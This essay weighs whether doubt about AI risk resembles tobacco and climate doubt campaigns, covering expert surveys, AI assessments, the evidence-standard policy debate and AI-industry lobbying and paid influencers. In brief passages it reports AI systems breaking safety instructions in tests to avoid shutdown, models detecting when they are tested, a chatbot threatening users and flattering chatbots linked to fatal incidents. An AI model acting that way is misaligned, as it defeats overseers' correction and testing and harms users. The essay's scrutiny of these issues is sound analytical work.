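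Farrell's *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) presents this as evidence that funding influences what such groups write. It may, but a company could instead have chosen groups that already wrote what it liked, which would be industrial selection again, this time of think tanks rather than cardiologists. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* more cautiously describes the earlier evidence as a correlation. Its own comparison of funding and claims had only 14 observations, too few to settle the question. Farrell also measured only what organizations published, not whether readers believed it or whether any legislator changed a vote, so his work can't be used to estimate the delay.

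### What lobbying did to one climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have required the United States to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. The House passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated that corporate lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives the chance as 55% without lobbying and 42% with it.

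Lobbying records list how much each company spent, but not which side it was on. To infer this, Meng and Rode used a prediction market where people had bet on whether the bill would pass. The market price tracked the bill's perceived chances from day to day. If a company's shares tended to fall when those chances rose, investors expected the bill to hurt the company. They then compared these expected gains and losses with lobbying spending, and used a game-theoretic model to calculate what the bill's chances would have been if nobody had lobbied.

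Companies that expected to gain from the bill also spent heavily. *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* reports that General Electric alone spent $53.7 million, more than any company that expected to lose. But the expected losers' lobbying was more effective per dollar, so lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. Multiplying that drop by the roughly $460 billion in climate damage if the bill failed gives an expected cost of about $60 billion.

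This estimate is the best available of how corporate influence affected a major climate law, but it measures the effect of lobbying, not of manufactured doubt. Among the companies likely to lose from the law, the biggest spenders on lobbying included FedEx, Boeing and Prudential Financial. They had reasons to worry about fuel prices or the value of their investments whether or not they accepted the science, and the spending records don't show what their lobbyists argued. Meng adds in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that distributing the revenue from emissions permits differently could have softened the opposition. That would work on a company worried about its costs but would do little to win over a senator who thought global warming was a hoax.

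Doubt could also have hurt the bill in ways the method doesn't measure. Advertisements and think-tank reports don't count as lobbying, and two decades of them may have helped hold the starting figure down to 55%. So the effect of doubt could be smaller or larger than 13 points. No one can convert a lower chance of passage directly into years of delay. Meng also lists other causes of the bill's failure: the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party.

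### Addiction, cost, free-riding and ideology

Governments might have moved slowly even if no company had hired a public relations firm. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that slow change on tobacco may have been "overdetermined", meaning that other causes would have been enough to cause it. Smoking was part of the culture, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave generously to politicians.

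Addiction is an obvious cause of continued smoking. *How to quit smoking, and a challenge to currently-standard individualistic theories* (2023) notes that the difficulty of quitting might make one skeptical that measures to reduce smoking would work. But addiction explains government inaction less well, because governments could have required warnings or restricted advertising before anyone quit. Addiction also made smokers more receptive to doubt, because people who can't easily stop have a strong motive to believe that the evidence is unsettled.

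Free-riding is a serious explanation for delay on climate. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while the whole world shares the benefit, so each country would prefer that others go first, even if everyone accepted the science. Free-riding explains little about the delay on tobacco or lead, though, because a country that gets lead out of its gasoline protects its own children.

Ideology is harder to separate from doubt campaigns. In the United States, Republicans have become much more skeptical of climate science than they were in the 1990s. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who took in more political news were more likely to doubt global warming, but news made no difference to their views on evolution. He concluded that their climate doubts came largely from political leaders and commentators,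 not simply from distrust of science that conflicts with their values. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, report that politicians in eight countries were more divided over human-caused climate change than citizens were, which fits Tesler's conclusion.

Companies may have supplied those leaders with their arguments, in which case the campaign worked partly through ideology. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give companies a smaller role. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an analysis of news coverage and found that skepticism followed messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They argue that Republicans were reacting against Democrats who took up the cause, and an experiment with 3,000 Americans supported this explanation. If they are right, much of the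 partisan divide could have opened without any corporate campaign. However, their polls can show only that messages and opinions moved together, and an experiment can show that party cues work but not how much of the historical change they caused.

Cost is the one rival explanation for delay that applies to every industry, since regulation always costs somebody money. Two cases from the chemical industry allow a rough comparison of the effects of cost and doubt. Once the makers of vinyl chloride could no longer dispute the hazard, they could argue only about cost, and the government set a strict limit before the end of 1974. Makers of leaded gasoline kept the hazard in dispute for about forty years. This suggests that arguments about cost delay regulation less on their own than when combined with doubt. But the vinyl chloride makers faced an agency with the legal power to set workplace limits,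 while the Surgeon General in 1925 had no such power over gasoline, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of the forty years were due to doubt.

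## How much agreement on AI risk is there to undermine?

Campaigns against research on tobacco and climate change attacked specific findings that nearly every specialist came to accept, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Research on AI risk has produced no single finding like that. Specialists broadly agree that AI systems are improving quickly, that people already misuse them, and that nobody can reliably control the most autonomous ones. But they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and their estimates sometimes differ by a factor of ten or more.

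### Two assessments

Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a regular review of the evidence, called the International AI Safety Report. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February and covers "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report. Twenty-nine countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, as Bengio confirmed.

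Both the advisers and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta could comment on drafts. The writers decided the final text, so no delegation could weaken a sentence by withholding its agreement, as Saudi Arabia did at the IPCC's meeting in Madrid. The drawback is that no government has endorsed the text, so a minister can praise the assessment and later ignore it without contradicting herself.

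Bengio and colleagues distinguish harms that have already occurred from those that remain uncertain but could be severe. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, though data on how often this happens are scarce. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release had also become less reliable because models were more likely to recognize a test. Bengio and colleagues consider a wide range of paths plausible through 2030, including slower progress, progress at the recent pace and dramatic acceleration.

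The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, despite a US vote against the appointments (Minkara, 2026). The members serve in a personal capacity and include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. The UN released the panel's preliminary findings on July 1 and expects the first full report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

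The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers much of the same ground and adds human rights, mental health and the concentration of power. It links chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. It reports that, in laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but its summary gives no probability for this.

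One of the panel's central statements is that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". (An agent is a system that plans and acts toward a goal on its own.) A member could accept that statement whether they think the chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in two, because people can agree that nobody has shown a technology to be safe and still disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

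The IPCC assigns probabilities to its terms, so "likely" means at least 66%. The summaries of both AI assessments mostly use "may", "could" and "plausible". Such words are hard to refute, which gives some protection against attack, but an official who has to compare the evidence with a standard of proof learns little from them. Bengio and colleagues did use forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make their scenarios more specific. The UN panel describes its text as a consensus that is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous", and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

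The two bodies also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. A third document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), records broad agreement among dozens of researchers on what to study. It draws on the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang worked on both. An opponent could correctly point out that these aren't three independent confirmations. But contributors to the International AI Safety Report also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who reject attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so Bengio did not simply recruit people who agreed with him.

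### What researchers answer when asked for a number

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers to the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The usually quoted extinction figures come from the 2023 survey.

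Grace and her colleagues describe that survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability of future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The second question asked about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The third limited the first question to the next 100 years, and its median was 5%.

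Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. (The 2024 paper has "greater than 10%", but if 51% had gone above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.)

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the survey's result is robust because differently worded questions got similar answers. The answers were similar in size but inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Respondents in the same survey also gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. A 69-year gap between two such similar events suggests that respondents had not thought the matter through.

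Nonresponse is another weakness. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of the researchers contacted had replied, and that those unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey. Suppose 41% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more. The share among all the researchers contacted would be 6% (0.41 × 0.15) if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower number, and 91% if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace's team took steps to limit the bias, but we can't tell from the survey alone where the true share falls between them.

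A larger change in who answers can outweigh all other differences between surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the first question before an event about existential risk. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times that of the AI researchers. The wording had changed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

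Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the 2023 survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Grace replies that at least one survey ought to ask about extinction. A British team let researchers describe their concerns in their own words, then sorted thousands of answers by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of those concerns were more immediate than extinction. Both results can be right, since someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still mention fraud or lost jobs first.

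*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. Or they may never have studied the arguments because the subject struck them as unpromising, in which case their unfamiliarity doesn't explain their view.

Some forecasts are short-term enough to check. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, and that five would still exceed 10% with practical safeguards in place. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion,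 which a single severe hurricane can cause. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but they aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower.

Some evidence of agreement also comes from inside the companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at companies and universities in 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun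 people's ability to understand or control it. They made their warning public, whereas Claude Teague told only his employer, R.J. Reynolds, what he had concluded about smoking.

Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. This is a view about policy that someone could hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 60%.

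### What differs from smoking and climate

Miller's three signs that an agreement reflects knowledge are shared terms, evidence from varied methods and a socially diverse group. The UN panel does well on social diversity, with members from every region of the world. The evidence that AI helps people commit crimes comes from a respectable mix of incident reports, company investigations and experiments, but estimates of the probability of extinction rest mostly on argument and informed guesswork. Terms are a problem throughout, because "catastrophe" can mean a costly hurricane season or humans losing control of AI.

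AI systems also change very fast. Cigarettes changed little enough that Doll and Hill's 1950 findings still applied when the Surgeon General reported in 1964. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks that take under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly three to eightfold between annual assessments.

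A company can therefore answer almost any finding by saying that it is about an old model. This may be honest and even correct the first time, because developers do fix faults. But if the company repeats that answer after each new release and won't let outsiders test the latest model, it is raising the standard of proof as evidence arrives.

The lack of precedent is the best reason for honest doubt about AI risk. Exxon's scientists were also forecasting, but they had an equation for the warming effect of carbon dioxide and could compare their projections with measured temperatures. Nobody has an equation for losing control of an AI system or past cases to count. A skeptic who says she can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 30% is describing the state of knowledge fairly.

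A lobbyist could misuse her honesty, though. "Experts can't agree on AI risk" is true of extinction but not of AI-assisted fraud, and a legislator who hears only the general statement may apply it to both. A lobbyist can make the strongest claims seem as uncertain as the weakest this way, without false data or fake experts. Advocates who lead with extinction estimates make this easier.

Of these features, the one that most favors strategic doubt is that the companies being assessed hold much of the evidence. DuPont could keep C8 in dispute for so long because outsiders had few studies of their own. Seventeen of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research and coding systems for internal use, out of public view. Outsiders would then be unable to check alarming or reassuring claims.

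Even a test run honestly can miss a dangerous fault. Suppose a model violates an important instruction once in every 1,000 uses. A test of 100 uses has a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and the tester would need about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. At a million uses a day, the model would commit about 1,000 violations daily. The problem is worse if the model can detect that it is being tested, because its behavior in tests may then not predict its behavior afterward, however many tests are run. Critics can also fairly ask whether the laboratory cases of AI systems avoiding shutdown depended on artificial setups, and researchers can answer that only by running better tests.

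### The case for waiting

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this passage and argues against it.

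The condition about "highly committal" policy matters because Bommasani and his co-authors did want governments to act, and called for incident reporting, testing and a registry. They worried about expensive rules that are hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues accept the same danger when they warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A law written around the models of 2023 might have burdened harmless systems while missing the agents that came later. And if a criminal could get the same help from a search engine, restricting the AI system would add cost but little safety. Researchers call the danger that an AI system adds beyond existing tools its "marginal risk", and Bommasani and his co-authors wanted more research to measure it.

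In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor write that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. The AI Impacts survey gives them some support, since its median estimates shifted illogically with the wording of the questions. Precaution also doesn't always favor regulation. A strict rule could itself cause a disaster, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer, and without data it's hard to say which hypothetical disaster should count for more.

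### The reply

Casper and his colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object to requiring a high standard of evidence before regulating because this can keep the evidence from emerging. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023. The company patched the problem but, according to Casper and his colleagues, never published a report on its cause. If a government regulates only once it has evidence, and companies decide what evidence to release, those companies can influence whether they are regulated.

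They add that some harms are harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily find and train away a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases remain in its associations between words. A government that acts only on what has been measured will tend to neglect harms like these subtler biases.

They also cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine flights before it broke up on the tenth. They are right that such a short clean record can't establish safety. But *Challenger* is a poor example of the need to act without evidence, because the evidence existed. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and warned against the launch, and managers overrode them.

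Casper and his colleagues also present three quotations and invite readers to guess the source of each. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, S. Fred Singer's 1990 writing about climate, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing the California bill. The three quotations sound alike, but the resemblance can't show whether the doubt in the 2024 letter was honest or strategic.

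Their criticism of Bommasani's milestones is stronger. He and his co-authors proposed four, including a classification of risks and research on marginal risk, but didn't specify how to tell when each had been reached. Casper and his colleagues point out that a reasonable classification of risks already existed. A demand for evidence is easier to trust when the people making it say what evidence would be enough. The tobacco companies' Frank Statement also promised research without naming a result that would settle the matter.

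### When waiting pays

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. But a government's decision about whether to regulate implies an estimate of the risk, even if the government never states one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and prevent $200 billion in damage if a risk is real. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the chance is below 5%.

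Now suppose the chance is 10% and a tenth of the damage would come in the first year. The table shows each policy's expected benefit minus its cost.

| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | $10 billion |
| Wait a year and learn whether the risk is real | $17 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt the rule | $8 billion |
| Spend $1 billion on disclosure, then learn whether the risk is real | $16 billion |

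In the second row, there is a 90% chance that the government finds no danger and spends nothing, and a 10% chance that it pays $10 billion to prevent the remaining $180 billion in damage. The expected net benefit is therefore 10% of $170 billion, or $17 billion. So waiting is the best policy if the evidence will arrive anyway, as Bommasani's side tends to assume. If companies keep the evidence to themselves, waiting is worse than acting at once, and paying for disclosure is better than either.

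Waiting also loses its advantage if the damage comes quickly. If half of it came in the first year, the figure in the second row would fall to $9 billion, less than the benefit of acting immediately. Both assessments describe this situation as an "evidence dilemma", in which proof may come too late to use. Researchers disagree most about how fast the damage would come and how likely it is, and no such calculation can determine either.

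The reply from Casper and his colleagues is therefore a good argument for rules that produce information and a weaker one for rules that restrict what companies build. If the available evidence is biased toward reassurance, the true risk is probably higher than it looks, but we can't infer how much higher from the bias alone. Casper and his colleagues make a similar distinction between "process" and "substantive" regulation, and they propose 15 goals for generating evidence.

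### The undisclosed ties

Casper and colleagues also accuse Bommasani's article of concealing conflicts of interest. They say five of its 17 authors had for-profit industry affiliations that the article didn't mention: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies, including Databricks and World Labs, that AI rules might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the affiliations.

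This was a lapse, because a legislator reading a call for strong evidence before regulation would want to know that a Meta executive had signed it. But it is weak evidence of a doubt campaign. Casper and his colleagues describe none of the other signs, such as private knowledge that contradicts the public claim. They also cite research by Abdalla and Abdalla in which a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money or a job from big technology companies. If nearly everyone in a field has such ties, they are little help in judging who is sincere, though hiding them is still wrong.

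Later work by the same people also counts against the idea of a campaign. After his veto, Newsom asked Li and two others to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that evidence includes "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", and lists modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as sources. Someone trying to delay regulation would probably narrow what counts as evidence, but the report broadened it. Liang was a senior adviser on the study and Stoica reviewed a draft. The list of contributors, however, again gives only university affiliations for Li, Liang and Stoica.

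### Where the two sides meet

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California require companies to publish information about their systems, protect whistleblowers, support outside testing and collect reports of harm. Casper and his colleagues want similar rules. The original disagreement was partly about labels, since Bommasani's high standard applied only to "highly committal" measures, and a duty to report incidents isn't one. By February 2026, Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the writing group for the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

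There is no agreement yet on what a government should do if companies disclose what they know and the evidence is still ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will accept costly limits at that point, while someone who thinks that number is meaningless will want to see harm before accepting them.

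## Do AI companies play down the risks, or play them up?

In 2018 Seth Baum looked for an organized campaign of doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and found none. The skeptics bought no advertisements and made much of their case in peer-reviewed journals. One skeptic published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher worried about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but apologized for it.

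Baum still saw reasons to expect a campaign. Some of the world's largest companies were working on advanced AI, and regulation could cost them money. They wouldn't have to invent doubts about the risk, because many scientists already sincerely held them. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so the evidence would stay uncertain and the doubts would be hard to dispel.

However, Baum found that only two of the 45 projects a survey had identified as trying to build AI that could reason across many subjects dismissed the risks. He thought the projects' parent companies might still dispute the danger in public, as ExxonMobil had done while its own scientists confirmed global warming. Since then, the industry has begun spending heavily on politics, as he expected. But the heads of some leading AI companies also warn the public about catastrophe, whereas cigarette makers spent decades avoiding warning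 the public about their products. Critics now accuse the AI industry of both hiding and exaggerating the risks.

### Counting corporate influence

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to catalog how AI companies influence their own regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, then counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two most common categories were influence over public discussion and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law.

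Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how often companies succeed in bending rules. Their count also depends on what reporters chose to cover, since 75 of the articles came from Reuters and the other 25 served to test the list. A copyright dispute adds to the total even if it has nothing to do with AI's dangers.

The most common arguments they found were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation. A person could make any of these arguments while accepting every finding about AI risk. These arguments are closer to the Global Climate Coalition's case against the Kyoto treaty than to the tobacco companies' claim that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer.

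If AI companies were copying the chemical industry, they might also be flooding regulators with technical studies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But companies have other ways to reach officials, and earlier research cited in the paper found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

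### Leading the Future

The AI industry's largest election campaign began in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders, according to federal filings cited in Bellingcat's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The Brockmans gave $25 million of that, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026).

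Leading the Future opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI. By early November 2026 it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to the super PACs Think Big, which focuses on Democrats, and American Mission, which focuses on Republicans. A rival network, Public First, supports AI safety rules and has received money from Anthropic.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). About 42% of that, or $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Manhattan who favors safety regulation. Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against him by February, when Public First's Democratic arm put in $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both networks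 pulled back after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

When Leading the Future launched, The Washington Post described its goal as quashing "a philosophical debate" over whether AI might overpower humanity, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. If the group's planners had written this themselves, it would be comparable to the oil industry's 1998 plan to make uncertainty part of the "conventional wisdom". But it is a newspaper's description, and the group spent much of its money on something else, so it doesn't establish that the group set out to create doubt about AI risk.

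Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads. Public First's super PACs also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. None of these four ads mentions AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads often left it out.

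The cryptocurrency industry had already used this method. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, organized a crypto super PAC whose attacks never mentioned crypto. The method could delay a law as effectively as doubt about the science does, but without challenging the risk assessment itself. A member of Congress may fully accept the International AI Safety Report and still vote against a safety bill because she has seen what happened to a colleague who supported one.

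According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the AI industry gave more than $180 million to affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, including money from Anthropic. The center wants tighter limits on political spending and compares the AI industry's efforts to those of crypto, oil and drug companies. In May 2026 it filed a complaint alleging that the AI super PACs American Mission and Think Big had concealed whom they were paying. It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two corporations registered in Delaware on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

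### Paid influencers and a site without reporters

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. US law lets this type of nonprofit keep its donors secret, so critics call its spending "dark money". Build American AI planned to start with a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). This is ordinary lobbying under the group's own name.

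Its work with influencers was less open. In the spring of 2026 a marketing agency offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she wrote about the offer for WIRED in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The agency offered deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI, according to excerpts published by The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The article describes a lifestyle influencer who told 1.4 million followers that the country needed to invest in American AI. The influencer labeled the post an advertisement but did not say that Build American AI had paid for it.

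Build American AI has also promoted its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads to collect the names, or about a dollar each. Those people did sign up, and all kinds of campaigners recruit through advertising, but calling them "grassroots" still misleads legislators about how the movement began.

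Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email asking for comment on a Tennessee AI bill from Michael Chen, a purported reporter at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston, who could find no such reporter. Johnston then examined the site and published his findings in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. An AI-text detector classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors can err, but the site's public code also included a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and settings for an "AI interviewer". The operators published 42 of the articles even though the site's automated editor had marked them as needing revision.

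About 15% of the articles were about AI. They criticized states regulating it, portrayed Anthropic negatively and blamed critics' rhetoric for violence against OpenAI. One targeted John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks. Acutus named the clients of his video business and reported that it had asked them whether they would keep working with him. His remark deserved criticism, but contacting his clients put pressure on his income without answering his claims about AI.

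Johnston connected Acutus to Leading the Future through business ties. Patrick Hynes, who runs a public relations firm, had shared Acutus articles. His firm listed the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. A client list doesn't show who ordered an article, and Johnston qualified his conclusion with "If I'm right".

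Leading the Future partly confirmed this, saying that a vendor had apparently used Acutus without the group's knowledge and that the group had ended the vendor's contract. Nobody has shown that Leading the Future asked for the articles or knew about them.

OpenAI's connection is less clear. The company says it has given no money or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI, and that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. Obsolete reports that Lehane helped set up the super PAC, though he says he plays no part in its daily operations, and that the head of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied that too. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that company filings name a former Targeted Victory executive as Build American AI's president, which ties the group to the consultancy but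 not to OpenAI. Brockman's donation and Lehane's early role are well documented, but the claim that OpenAI controls the groups is an inference.

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Its author, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their shortened links passed through the same tracking address. He connected the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm under whose contract terms creators earn a fee when followers click or sign up. Only one post both disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Dowdell inferred payment for the other posts from their links, and the client is often unknown. Urban Legend declined to comment.

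He found at least two dozen AI campaigns. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about China and chips. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", people who warn of catastrophe, while three took a cautious view of AI. The campaigns don't look like one coordinated effort by the AI industry, since OpenAI was among the targets and Urban Legend works for clients with conflicting aims. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, also mention a similar paid campaign for stricter AI rules.

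The Midas Project, the organization behind Model Republic, has an interest in the dispute. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* identifies it as an AI safety nonprofit led by executive director Johnston, who says the same political network targeted him through an anonymous account. One reader complained that Model Republic did not say who its author was or where the money came from. These are fair reasons to check its work, and much of the evidence can be checked because anyone could inspect the code and follow the links. But inferring a paying client from a link depends on the investigators' judgment.

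### Who pays for research on AI?

A company that wants to influence a risk assessment would do better to influence the research behind it. Birhane and colleagues review several ways AI companies support academics. Some professors draw a company salary while publishing under their university's name. Companies also sponsor doctoral students and joint grants, and they control much of the data and computing power that researchers need to study large models.

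The companies also sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which accepted Birhane and colleagues' own paper. Sponsorship evidently did not keep out severe criticism of the sponsors. But a few critical papers are limited reassurance, because the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner simulated works without corrupting anyone. If a company gives model access mainly to people who study small, fixable faults, those people will publish more and train more students.

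One way to test for this would be to compare the conclusions of researchers with and without industry ties, as Barnes and Bero did for secondhand smoke. Birhane and colleagues cataloged the ties in AI but did not make that comparison. The comparison would be harder for AI because few senior researchers have no industry ties.

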